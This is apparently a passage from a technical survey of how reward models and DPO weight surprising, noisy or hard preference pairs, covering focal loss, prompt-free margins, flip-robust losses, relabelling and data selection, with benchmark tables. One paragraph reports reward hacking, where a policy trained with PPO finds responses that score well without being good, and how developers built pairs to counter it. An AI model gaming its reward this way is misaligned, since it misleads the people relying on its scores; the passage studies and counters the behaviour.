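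Chat Hard and Safety moved the other way. On Skywork, the selected tenth raised Chat Hard from 68.9 to 77.9 and Safety from 80.1 to 84.5. The total score therefore combines gains in some categories with losses in others, so a developer who cares about refusals may judge the method differently from one who cares about mathematics.

The DPO results are stronger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on each selection and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training on their subset beat training on the full data in seven of eight comparisons, four with length control and four without. On Skywork, the length-controlled win rate was 20.56% with the selected pairs and 18.13% with all of them. But a random tenth reached 19.60%, so more than half of that gain came from training on less data. On SHP and UltraFeedback, the length-controlled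 win rates for the subset and the full set differed by less than 0.1 points.

Several further checks support the selection method. Using Gemma 2 or Tulu 3 models as selectors gave Skywork totals of 74.9 and 75.0, close to the original 75.9. Choosing the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0, so the method doesn't just find long responses, although the pairs it picks are somewhat longer than average. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training on the selected tenth gave 70.5, compared with 68.0 for a random tenth and 71.1 for the full set. If a suitable selector already exists, the whole procedure takes 83 minutes on Skywork, compared with 126 for DPO on all the pairs.

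The most revealing check varied how many SHP pairs to keep.

| Share of SHP kept | Total | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8 | 67.7 | 58.7 | 61.8 | 54.6 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 80.6 | 55.3 |
| 15% | 71.1 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.0 |
| 30% | 69.8 | 80.7 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 56.1 |
| 100% | 70.1 | 82.0 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 56.2 |

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest gaps gave by far the worst result, so a lower gap doesn't always mean a more useful pair. The small number of pairs doesn't easily explain this, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and the same model scored 73.3 with only 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback. It seems more likely that the pairs with the very lowest gaps are wrong, odd or unlearnable, and that the useful ones have slightly larger gaps. This is a guess, because there is no result for a random 5% to compare against.

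### Where the gradient peaks

Qi and colleagues justify their ranking by arguing that pairs with a gap near zero produce the largest gradients. They write the gradient factor as σ(−βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, Δ is the gap and β is positive, and they mistakenly state that it reaches its maximum of ½ at Δ = 0. The factor is the prediction error, 1 − p, and it keeps rising toward 1 as the gap becomes negative, as the limits they give immediately afterwards show.

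They set negative gaps aside because, they argue, a well-aligned dataset shouldn't contain them, but their selection rule picks pairs with negative gaps first. It sorts by the signed value, so a pair with a gap of −4 comes before one at −1, which comes before one at 0. If the selector disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, every selected pair has a negative gap.

Qi and colleagues describe the selected pairs as boundary cases, and they support this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at p = ½. But with β = 1, a gap of −4 corresponds to a probability of 0.018 and an entropy of only 0.09, compared with 0.69 at a gap of zero. For such a pair, the selector strongly favors the response that the label rejects. Their rule ranks the pair among the first to keep, although an entropy rule would rank it among the last. Their experiments therefore tested selection by surprise,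 while their entropy argument supports weighting by uncertainty.

The corrected gradient fits the rule they used, since sorting by signed gap picks the pairs with the largest prediction error. But it also means we can't assume these pairs are merely close calls. Some may be, while others have labels to which a fairly capable model assigns very low probability.

### Counterexamples to a shortcut

Another argument for surprising pairs is that they can contradict the shortcuts a reward model learns first. Shortcuts are features that predict many labels without being what annotators wanted. Length is the usual example. If the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a model can do fairly well by counting words. It will misjudge the pairs in which the shorter response was better, and only those pairs contradict the shortcut.

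If the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, a reward model that has learned only length minimizes the ordinary loss by giving the longer response a probability of 0.80. At that point, the gradients from pairs that fit the rule and pairs that contradict it cancel out, so the loss doesn't reduce the model's reliance on length until the model learns another feature that explains the labels better.

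Where the pairs that favour length and the counterexamples would otherwise balance, extra weight for surprising pairs gives the counterexamples more influence. The probability for the longer response settles at about 0.63 under standard focal loss with γ = 2, compared with about 0.74 under InternLM2's version. The model relies less on length, which leaves more of the preferences to be explained by other features, such as whether the answer is correct.

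The case for the ordinary loss used the same calculation to show how focal loss distorts a real 70% preference. Pulling the probability down to 0.63 is a correction if people don't care about length, but an error if they do want the longer answer four times out of five. A weight based only on p is the same in both situations.

There is also some evidence that a mild version of the weight doesn't remove shortcuts. In the hard subset of RM-Bench, the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one. The Qwen3-8B baseline in *AdaJudge*, trained with a focal loss and scoring from the last token, got 93.1% of the easy comparisons right but only 34.8% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. The full *AdaJudge* model raised the hard score to 43.0%, still below chance. The focal weight may still have helped, since an otherwise identical model trained with the ordinary loss might have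 done worse, but it left a strong preference for elaborate style in place.

### Splitting the margin by prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, propose a more targeted signal. They start from the usual argument for surprising pairs, which is that a model has trouble telling the responses apart when the margin is near zero or negative, and so should train more on those pairs. They then argue that the total margin combines two things that training should treat differently.

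They start by testing QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model. They took pairs from its training data and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. If the model's scores reflected how well a response answers the question, the margin between the two responses' scores should change when the question changes. Instead, the margins stayed centred on their original values, so much of the model's preference depended on the responses alone.

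To measure this, Mao and colleagues write the margin as the sum of a prompt-related gap and a prompt-free gap. The prompt-free gap is the value g for which σ(margin − g) averages ½ over prompts, so subtracting g from the margin under every prompt leaves the model undecided on average. The average gives more weight to prompts under which the responses were likely to have been written.

Suppose a pair has a margin of 2 under its own prompt and margins of 1.5 and 1 under two others, with equal weights. The prompt-free gap g is 1.5, because subtracting 1.5 from each margin leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5, whose logistic values average exactly ½. Only the remaining 0.5 of the original margin depends on the prompt. The average always falls as the subtracted value rises, so a computer can find g by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. This requires no second reward model, but the existing one has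 to score the same two responses under several prompts.

During training, the method draws pairs and calculates their prompt-free gaps. Pairs below a moving threshold enter the next update with the ordinary loss. Pairs above it go back into the pool and can be drawn again a limited number of times. The method sets the threshold by clustering recent gaps into a low group and a high group, then averaging the boundary between them over time so that one unusual batch doesn't move it far.

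This rule and an ordinary rule based on surprise can pick opposite pairs. If a pair has a prompt-free gap of 2 and a prompt-related gap of −2, its margin is zero, so a surprise rule would give it priority. Mao and colleagues would put it back, because raising the margin may strengthen a bias that is already too strong. A pair with a prompt-free gap of 0 and a prompt-related gap of 3 would count as finished under a surprise rule, but training on it would continue under theirs. The two rules agree most clearly on counterexamples to a shortcut, such as a pair whose preferred answer is short when the model favours length, because both the prompt-free gap and the total margin tend to be low.

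Mao and colleagues tested this case by building a dataset from SHP in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, a small Llama 3.2 model quickly developed a large prompt-free preference for length. Prioritized training gave it more of the pairs whose preferred response was shorter, and its average on *RewardBench* rose from 50.6 to 55.8. Chat rose from 78.0 to 86.8 and Safety from 36.4 to 45.1. Chat Hard rose only from 29.8 to 31.1, so the model still got most of the harder comparisons wrong.

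Another experiment added copies of SHP pairs with the labels reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. If the original label favoured the longer response, the instruction was to answer as briefly as possible, and if it favoured the shorter one, the instruction was to answer at the greatest possible length, so each reversed label is correct for its new prompt. If a model ignores the prompts, each copy contradicts its original. Ordinary training on the mixture scored 46.4, while prioritized training scored 51.6, close to the 52.0 reached with the original pairs alone.

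Gains on ordinary datasets were larger. The scores below are *RewardBench* averages over three random seeds. RRM, the other baseline, adds artificial pairs that contain responses to other prompts.

| Model and training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Low prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, RLHFlow | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B, RLHFlow | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 63 | 67 | 72 |
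| Mistral 7B, SHP | 55 | 58 | 64 |

Prioritized training also improved the final responses. Llama 3 8B wrote 32 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and a reward model trained on SHP picked the best. The length-controlled win rate was 35.8% when the reward model was trained the ordinary way and 44.7% with prioritized training.

These gains are among the largest reported for any reweighting method, and the spread between seeds was only one to four points. They support giving priority to some low-margin pairs, but they don't show that surprise itself is the right signal, because neither baseline, ordinary training or RRM, prioritizes pairs by total margin. The theory suggests that prioritizing pairs by low total margin would do worse, since it would include pairs whose low margin hides a strong bias.

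A prompt-free preference may not always be a prejudice. An answer full of insults is worse than a polite one under almost any prompt, and a reward model should score it lower. The method postpones pairs like this once the model has learned them firmly. Safety scores improved in every experiment on ordinary datasets, including from 67 to 81 for Llama 3 on RLHFlow, so the postponement doesn't appear to have hurt safety there. Another way to find the pairs that contribute to a bias is to use susceptibilities, which estimate how a behaviour would change if certain data counted slightly more.

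### Collecting new pairs around errors

A developer who learns where a reward model fails can also collect more examples of that failure, instead of giving more weight to those already in the dataset. InternLM2's developers did this during reinforcement learning. As PPO trains a language model to earn high rewards, the model tends to find responses that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. After each round of training, they looked for patterns of reward hacking and built preference pairs to expose them, using responses from early and late in the round. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* states that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely prevent a given pattern.

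A set of 100 pairs is about 0.004% the size of a training set of 2.4 million. If the claim holds generally, a few pairs aimed at a known fault can have an effect far out of proportion to their number, as advocates of surprising pairs would predict. But these pairs were unusual because the developers already knew which response was fraudulent, so they could be confident that the label was right and the reward model was wrong.

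The Skywork-Reward-V2 team used a similar step when collecting its dataset. It trained a reward model and tested it on pairs whose labels people had verified. It then searched a large pool of unverified pairs for ones resembling those the model had got wrong, had people and language-model judges check their labels, and trained again. The finished models' leading benchmark scores also depend on later filtering and on the 26 million curated pairs, so one cannot tell from the scores alone how much the search around errors contributed.

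Both projects checked or constructed the labels of the new pairs before training on them. A loss that multiplies the weight of surprising pairs doesn't include this step, so it amplifies mistaken labels as much as correct ones.

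## The case for discounting surprising pairs because their labels may be wrong

Suppose that a random 10% of the labels in a dataset name the wrong response, and that a reward model well calibrated to the correct labels gives one recorded label a probability of 0.02. The probability that the annotator held this unlikely preference and the label is right is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The probability that the annotator preferred the other response and the label was flipped is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. The probability that the recorded label is wrong is therefore 0.098 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.84.

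Researchers who want to discount surprising pairs start from this calculation. The ordinary loss gives such a pair nearly its largest possible gradient, and five times out of six that gradient points the wrong way. For a flip rate ε, the general formula is

probability that the label is wrong = ε(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

The probability that the label is wrong equals one half when p equals the flip rate ε, and it falls quickly as p rises above ε. With a 10% flip rate and p = 0.30, it is only 0.21, even though the pair is still surprising. The argument therefore supports a steep discount only for the most surprising labels.

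The formula assumes that p is calibrated to the correct labels, but ordinary training on flipped labels calibrates it to the observed ones. The label in the example would then get 0.116 instead of 0.02, and the formula would put the chance of a flip at 0.46 instead of 0.84. Overconfidence makes the estimate too high. If the model's margins are twice as large as they should be, a label given 0.02 should have been given 0.125, and the chance of a flip is 0.44. A network that has memorized its training labels gives every one of them a probability near 1, so none looks suspicious. The worst case is a model that is confidently wrong about a whole class of pairs. If annotators prefer the recorded response in 80% of the pairs to which the model gives 0.02, the chance of a flip is 0.03, while the formula gives 0.84.

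### Building flips into the likelihood

A developer who expects flips can include them in the probability of seeing each label. That probability is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which simplifies to (1 − 2ε)p + ε. Training then minimizes its negative logarithm, and the gradient factor becomes

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary 1 − p. The table uses ε = 0.1.

| p | Probability that the label is wrong | Ordinary gradient factor | Factor with flips in the likelihood |
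|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The new factor peaks at p = 0.25 and falls to zero as p does, because any label could be the result of a flip. However small p gets, the probability of seeing the recorded label stays above 0.1, so the loss levels off at −log 0.1 = 2.30. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.03 makes the label 50% more likely under the ordinary model but only 7% more likely when flips are possible, so changing the margin does little to reduce the loss.

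The factor also equals the ordinary push towards the label times the probability that the label is right, minus the push towards the opposite label times the probability that the original label is wrong. At p = 0.02, this is 0.98 × 0.155 − 0.02 × 0.845 = 0.135.

This discount keeps the model calibrated, which a fixed weight of p does not. If 70% of annotators prefer response A and 10% of labels are flipped, 66% of the recorded labels favour A. With the ordinary loss, the model's predicted probability for A settles at 0.66. With flips included in the likelihood, it settles at the true 0.70, but only if the developer assumes the right flip rate. If the assumed rate is 20%, the prediction settles at 0.77. If it is 34% or more, the prediction moves towards 1 and the model treats every minority label as an error.

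### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Label smoothing treats every label as only partly certain. With a smoothing constant c, the loss is −(1 − c) log p − c log(1 − p), and its gradient factor is 1 − p − c. With c = 0.1, a pair at p = 0.02 has a factor of 0.88 instead of the ordinary 0.98. Because smoothing subtracts the same 0.1 from every pair's factor, this pair gets 2.2 times the gradient of a pair at p = 0.5, up from 1.96 times under the ordinary loss. Smoothing protects against flipped labels when p is above 0.9, where the factor is negative and pulls the margin back. This stops the network from becoming certain of any label, including a wrong one. The version for DPO is called cDPO.

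Robust DPO, from 2024, uses a correction that is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. The corrected loss is

[−(1 − c) log p + c log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2c),

where c is the assumed flip rate. Its gradient factor is 1 − p + c/(1 − 2c), so with c = 0.1 every pair gets an extra push of 0.125. That seems backwards for a method meant to resist errors, since the pair at 0.02 now has a factor of 1.11. But correct labels outnumber flipped ones, and across many similar pairs the extra pushes offset the damage the flips do. In the 70% example, robust DPO also settles at 0.70. On a single pair with a single label nothing offsets the extra push, so a network that can memorize its data keeps widening the margin even when the label is wrong.

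*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) sets a stricter standard using the influence function from robust statistics, which measures how far the trained parameters move when a small share of flipped pairs enters the data. It requires a loss to be "redescending", meaning that this influence falls to zero as the probability the model gives to the label approaches zero. The paper shows that DPO, cDPO and robust DPO all fail, because the influence levels off at a constant above zero. Smoothing lowers the constant and robust DPO raises it, as expected from the gradient factors above.

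They also list Dr. DPO, another robust variant, as a failure, but this looks like a mistake. Dr. DPO minimizes −β′ log of the average of p^(1/β′), where β′ is a positive constant. Differentiating this gives each pair a weight proportional to p^(1/β′), which does fall to zero for the most surprising pairs.

### Losses that fall to zero

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. It borrows from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory the idea that the value people assign to gains and losses flattens as they grow. KTO subtracts a reference point from a response's implicit reward, passes the result through a logistic function (with the sign reversed for undesirable responses), and maximizes the output without taking its logarithm. The gradient is therefore scaled by p(1 − p), where p is the logistic output, so a response has almost no effect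 on training if the model strongly contradicts its mark or has already learned it.

Fujisawa and colleagues propose Hölder-DPO, which keeps the pairwise comparison and multiplies a flipped pair's influence by p^γ. With their default of γ = 2, a pair at p = 0.02 keeps 0.04% of its ordinary influence. They train with an approximate loss, −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ) for each pair, which has a gradient factor of γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)², or 6p²(1 − p)² with the default.

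| Loss | p = 0.02 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.50 | Limit as p falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, c = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO, c = 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Flips in the likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |
| KTO's p(1 − p) | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO as trained, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0 |

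Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, since the learning rate can rescale a whole row. Hölder-DPO reduces the weight of extreme pairs far more than the other methods do. With γ = 2, it also loses calibration, because opposing labels push the model equally hard and it moves towards certainty, as it does with a fixed weight of p. With γ = 1, the trained loss is the squared error (1 − p)² minus a constant, and the model does settle at 0.70. The default therefore suits tasks with one right answer better than questions on which people really disagree.

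Fujisawa and colleagues first tested Hölder-DPO on a suitable task, in which GPT-2 Large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was more positive. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and trained on 10,000 of them, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate, over ten random seeds.

The trained model can also be used to look for flipped labels. A formula estimates the flip rate from the model's probabilities, and the method flags that share of the pairs, starting with those whose labels the model gives the lowest probability. The table shows the results with 40% of the labels flipped. The last column follows from the previous two.

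| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 86% |

The default flags few correct labels but misses nearly half of the flipped ones. After removing the flagged pairs, about 24% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. A γ of 6 does better here, but a developer who doesn't know the flip rate has no obvious way to choose it.

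Hölder-DPO again beat every alternative on a dialogue dataset with up to 40% of its labels flipped, and it detected the flips almost perfectly. Most of that dataset's preferred responses were GPT-4's replacements for weaker originals, so flipped labels were probably easier to spot than in ordinary data. A harder test used multilingual conversations from OASST1, a public dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped. The figures are win rates judged by GPT-4.

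| Loss | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The two losses that give the most surprising pairs almost no weight came first and second. Robust DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO, so an unbiased correction wasn't enough on its own.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) without flipping any labels themselves, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Training on the rest improved every training method they tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. If the detection step works, a developer may do better by using the robust loss to clean the dataset and the ordinary loss to train on it.

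### Flipping labels by vote

If a label is wrong with a probability of 0.84, the opposite label is right with the same probability, so discarding the pair wastes information. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to recover this information in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About a quarter of the averages were negative, favoring the rejected response, even though all ten models had trained on the original labels.

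In one pair, the prompt is a question about how to study efficiently for a test. "That's a tough one" is labelled better than a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average margin is −5.86. At that margin, the gradient factor is 0.997 under the ordinary loss and 0.02 under the loss whose likelihood assumes that 10% of labels are flipped.

To check the averages, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set. It agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% of those near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. If GPT-4's labels are reliable, flipping the human labels in the lowest group would correct far more of them than it spoiled, but flipping those near zero would not help.

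They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths made them much better. This second test is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it seems, because the method picked these pairs for contradicting the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained only on them would learn the opposite of that pattern whether the labels were mistakes or legitimate exceptions.

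The final comparison used each reward model to train a language model with PPO and no KL penalty. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each language model's answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. Some versions added a margin target based on the average vote. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Change to reward model training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
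| Flip the lowest 10% | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Flip the lowest 10%, add margin target | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 |
| Smooth labels with negative averages, add margin target | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Margin target alone | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 |

Flipping labels greatly improved harmlessness and made no net difference to helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts are especially noisy. Fujisawa and colleagues read the pairs their method had flagged in the same dataset and found something similar. On prompts that a model should refuse, both responses often supplied the requested information, and annotators had ranked them inconsistently.

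The relabelled reward models were less accurate than the baseline on the original validation labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the baseline had fitted the noise, since the relabelled models performed more steadily on GPT-4's labels. But GPT-4 models were used to judge both the labels and the finished answers, so if GPT-4 shares a bias with the ten reward models, relabelling toward that bias would look like an improvement.

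### Noise-robust reward models in 2026

The methods so far judge each label by the model's probability for that pair. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, also compare it with predictions for similar texts. Their system, SelectiveRM, matches labels with model predictions using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections of items with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for a match is the squared distance between the two texts' representations plus the loss between the label of one and the prediction for the other. A label that disagrees with the predictions for similar texts therefore incurs a high penalty when matched.

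Standard optimal transport has to match every label, including wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share, such as 80%, and the unmatched labels get no weight in that update. Pan and colleagues set the share to one minus the flip rate estimated by Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors. The model scores single responses rated high or low, so this isn't a direct test of the Bradley-Terry loss.

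They flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured squared error on unaltered test labels, where lower is better.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Match all labels, using text similarity | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Match some labels, ignoring text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

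The best competing method scored 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Leaving labels out without considering text similarity produced most of the improvement, and using text similarity added between 0.002 and 0.005. The reward model also helped in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with it gave safe answers to 74.5% of the adversarial prompts in HarmBench, compared with 72.7% when the reward model used the ordinary loss. On another set of toxic prompts, the rate of safe answers rose from 21.7% to 26.8%.

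Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the example and that complex prompts cause more of them. Yet the flip rates they vary in their experiments depend only on whether the original rating was high or low, which makes the errors easier to spot.

Their survey of public datasets also shows how uncertain flip rates are. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, while Hölder-DPO's estimate was 25%. A label at p = 0.3 has a 0.44 probability of being wrong if the flip rate is 25% and a 0.60 probability if it is 39%, so the choice of estimate determines whether the label is more likely right or wrong. For SHP, Cleanlab flagged 48%. A rate so close to half may mean only that nobody can tell whether a response was preferred without seeing the one it was compared with.

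Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response, have a different source of label errors. Software usually labels a step by sampling several continuations from it and checking whether they reach the correct final answer. A wrong step is labeled correct if a continuation later fixes the mistake, and a correct step is labeled wrong if later errors lead every continuation to a wrong answer.

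In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) correct both kinds of error. A language model first reads each successful continuation and rejects it as evidence if a later step explicitly corrected the one being labelled. They then train a reward model on the remaining labels. Where its score differs from a label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score, retrain and repeat. For example, a step labelled 1 but scored 0.1 gets a new label of 0.1. The model that produced the score then gets no gradient from that step, which amounts to a weight of zero, while a newly trained model learns to treat the step as probably wrong.

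On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the raw labels had an average F1 score of 30.4 out of 100 (F1 combines two accuracy rates). Checking for later corrections raised it to 44.3, and replacing labels raised it to 57.4. The gain was smaller when the reward model was used to choose among eight solutions. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the raw labels to 75.9%, but taking the most common answer scored 75.8%.

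*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how random label flips affect gradient size for a model that already has the ideal parameters. Let q be the true probability that a step is correct. Without flips, the average squared gradient is q(1 − q) times the squared length of the step's representation. A flip rate of η replaces q(1 − q) with (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η. At q = 0.5, this equals 0.25 whatever the flip rate, so flips add no gradient noise on undecided examples. At q = 0.98, a 10% flip rate raises it from 0.020 to 0.112, an almost sixfold increase. Discounting surprising labels removes most of the noise on clear examples like these.

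### When the model is wrong and the label is right

The main objection to all these methods is that a confidently wrong model will discard the labels that could correct it. One example is the earlier model that learned only length from data in which 80% of labels favour the longer response. Under the ordinary loss, it predicts a 0.80 probability that the longer response is preferred. If the likelihood assumes that 10% of labels are flipped, that probability rises to 0.875. If it assumes 20%, the probability moves towards 1, and the model treats every pair in which the shorter response was better as mislabelled. A model that uses only length cannot distinguish a dataset with 20% flipped labels from one with 20% real counterexamples.

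Experiments with random flips don't test this objection. Random flips are spread evenly, so correct labels still form the majority for every kind of prompt, and the flips will be surprising under a model that learns the majority pattern. Fujisawa and colleagues explicitly assume that a model close to the truth gives flipped labels a negligible probability. This assumption fails when the pair is a close call, because even a model close to the truth would give the flipped label a probability near one half. A shared misconception also breaks the assumption, because the model never gets close to the truth.

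Hölder-DPO can't discount any label until training has moved the model, because every pair in DPO starts at p = ½. This delay offers some protection, since if correct patterns are also the most common ones, the model may learn them before it begins to disregard exceptions. A shortcut that is common and easy to learn would have the same advantage.

Wang and colleagues rely on agreement among ten models, which guards against errors specific to one training run but does little against a shared bias, because all ten were trained on the same pairs. If length predicts most labels, all ten can be wrong about the same short answers. SelectiveRM's text representations stay fixed during training, so the model can't change them to fit its own mistakes, but they come from an existing reward model that may have its own biases. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors form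 systematic patterns that look like valid ones.

For process reward models, evidence about a label's reliability can come from outside the model being trained. Li and colleagues judge how reliable a positive label is by the share of 16 sampled continuations that succeeded. When only one or two did, the success was often a fluke, and the step acts in training like an incorrect step labeled correct. When they compared two subsets, each a quarter of the data and with similar shares of incorrect steps, the one with more reliable positive labels produced the better model. Training on 10% of the data, selected for both reliable labels and a mix of correct and incorrect steps, matched training on the full dataset. Even a strong bias in the reward model can't cause this selection rule to reject a label, because the success counts are computed before training starts.

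Xie and colleagues also start with an outside check, which they use to justify trusting the reward model afterwards. They argue that few errors remain after the language model filters the labels, so when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction. But many errors may have remained. With the same pair of models that produced their training labels, the filtered labels matched human judgments on only 69.3% of test steps. If the training labels were no better, about three in ten were wrong when the reward model began replacing them. Even so, the replacements improved the ProcessBench score by 13 points, so a model trained on many imperfect labels can evidently correct more labels than it spoils.

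## The case for leaving out pairs that are too hard for the model

In one pair from Argilla's DPO mix, a public preference dataset, the prompt is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The label is correct because only the preferred response gives the right total, but a model that can't add numbers this long can't tell which total is right. Gradient descent will still widen the margin between the two responses' scores, so the model has to rely on some other difference, such as the commas that only the rejected response puts in its numbers. Learning to prefer numbers without commas could then make it judge other pairs less accurately.

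Chengqian Gao, Haonan Li and colleagues argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that overly difficult pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. They recommend leaving these pairs out, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. The same pairs may be useful to a larger model.

A toy experiment in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how sound comparisons can make a limited model worse. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers that of the second, which is the best. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO raised the first response's probability to 0.47 and cut the second's to 0.21. The average reward was 0.895, below the 1.0 that equal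 probabilities would earn. With ten comparisons of each kind, the average was 1.17. The harm came from having so many comparisons of one kind, so the example supports only half of Gao and colleagues' claim. They also need to show that difficult pairs cause the harm.

### Measuring difficulty on held-out pairs

Gao and colleagues first measured each pair's learned step, the training step after which its DPO margin stays above 0.4 (a predicted probability of about 0.60). They measured it only on pairs held out from training, so a pair couldn't count as easy just because the model had seen it early.

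They trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different subsets of UltraFeedback. The learned steps of 300 test pairs ranged from 1 to 948, and the order was much the same in all 40 runs. This suggests that difficulty depends partly on the pair, not only on the run. It doesn't show why a pair is hard, however. Models would also learn a mislabeled pair late in every run, because its label contradicts the rest of the data.

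Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which takes too much compute for a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss instead. They split the dataset in half, train a DPO model on each half, and have each model score the other half. They do this with three random splits, which gives six models and three losses for each pair, and average the losses. For the four models, the correlation between this average and the learned step was between 0.92 and 0.93.

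A pair has a high validation loss when its label surprises a model that has trained on similar pairs but not on that one. Training loss can miss such pairs because the model may have memorized their labels. Selecting pairs by validation loss also gives different results from selecting those with close ratings. When Gao and colleagues divided the data into easy, medium and difficult groups, the groups overlapped heavily in response length and in the gap between the two responses' scores, whether the scores came from GPT-4 or a reward model.

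### What happens when hard pairs enter training

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each on UltraFeedback and on the 7,000 pairs of the Argilla mix, with three random seeds. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and on only the easiest pairs in random order (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla).

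Both ways of favouring easy pairs beat the random order on all four models and both datasets. In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues estimated that the hard pairs lowered the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4% overall. They tuned the learning rate for the random order and reused it for both methods that favoured easy pairs, so tuning can't explain the advantage of the easy pairs.

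All these win rates come from ArmoRM, a reward model that compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval prompts. ArmoRM scores well on *RewardBench*, but hard pairs may teach a quality that it doesn't reward. If so, a lower win rate would not mean that the language model was worse.

To test the capacity claim itself, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, ten times each, from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to ArmoRM's win rates and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. The peak was at 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

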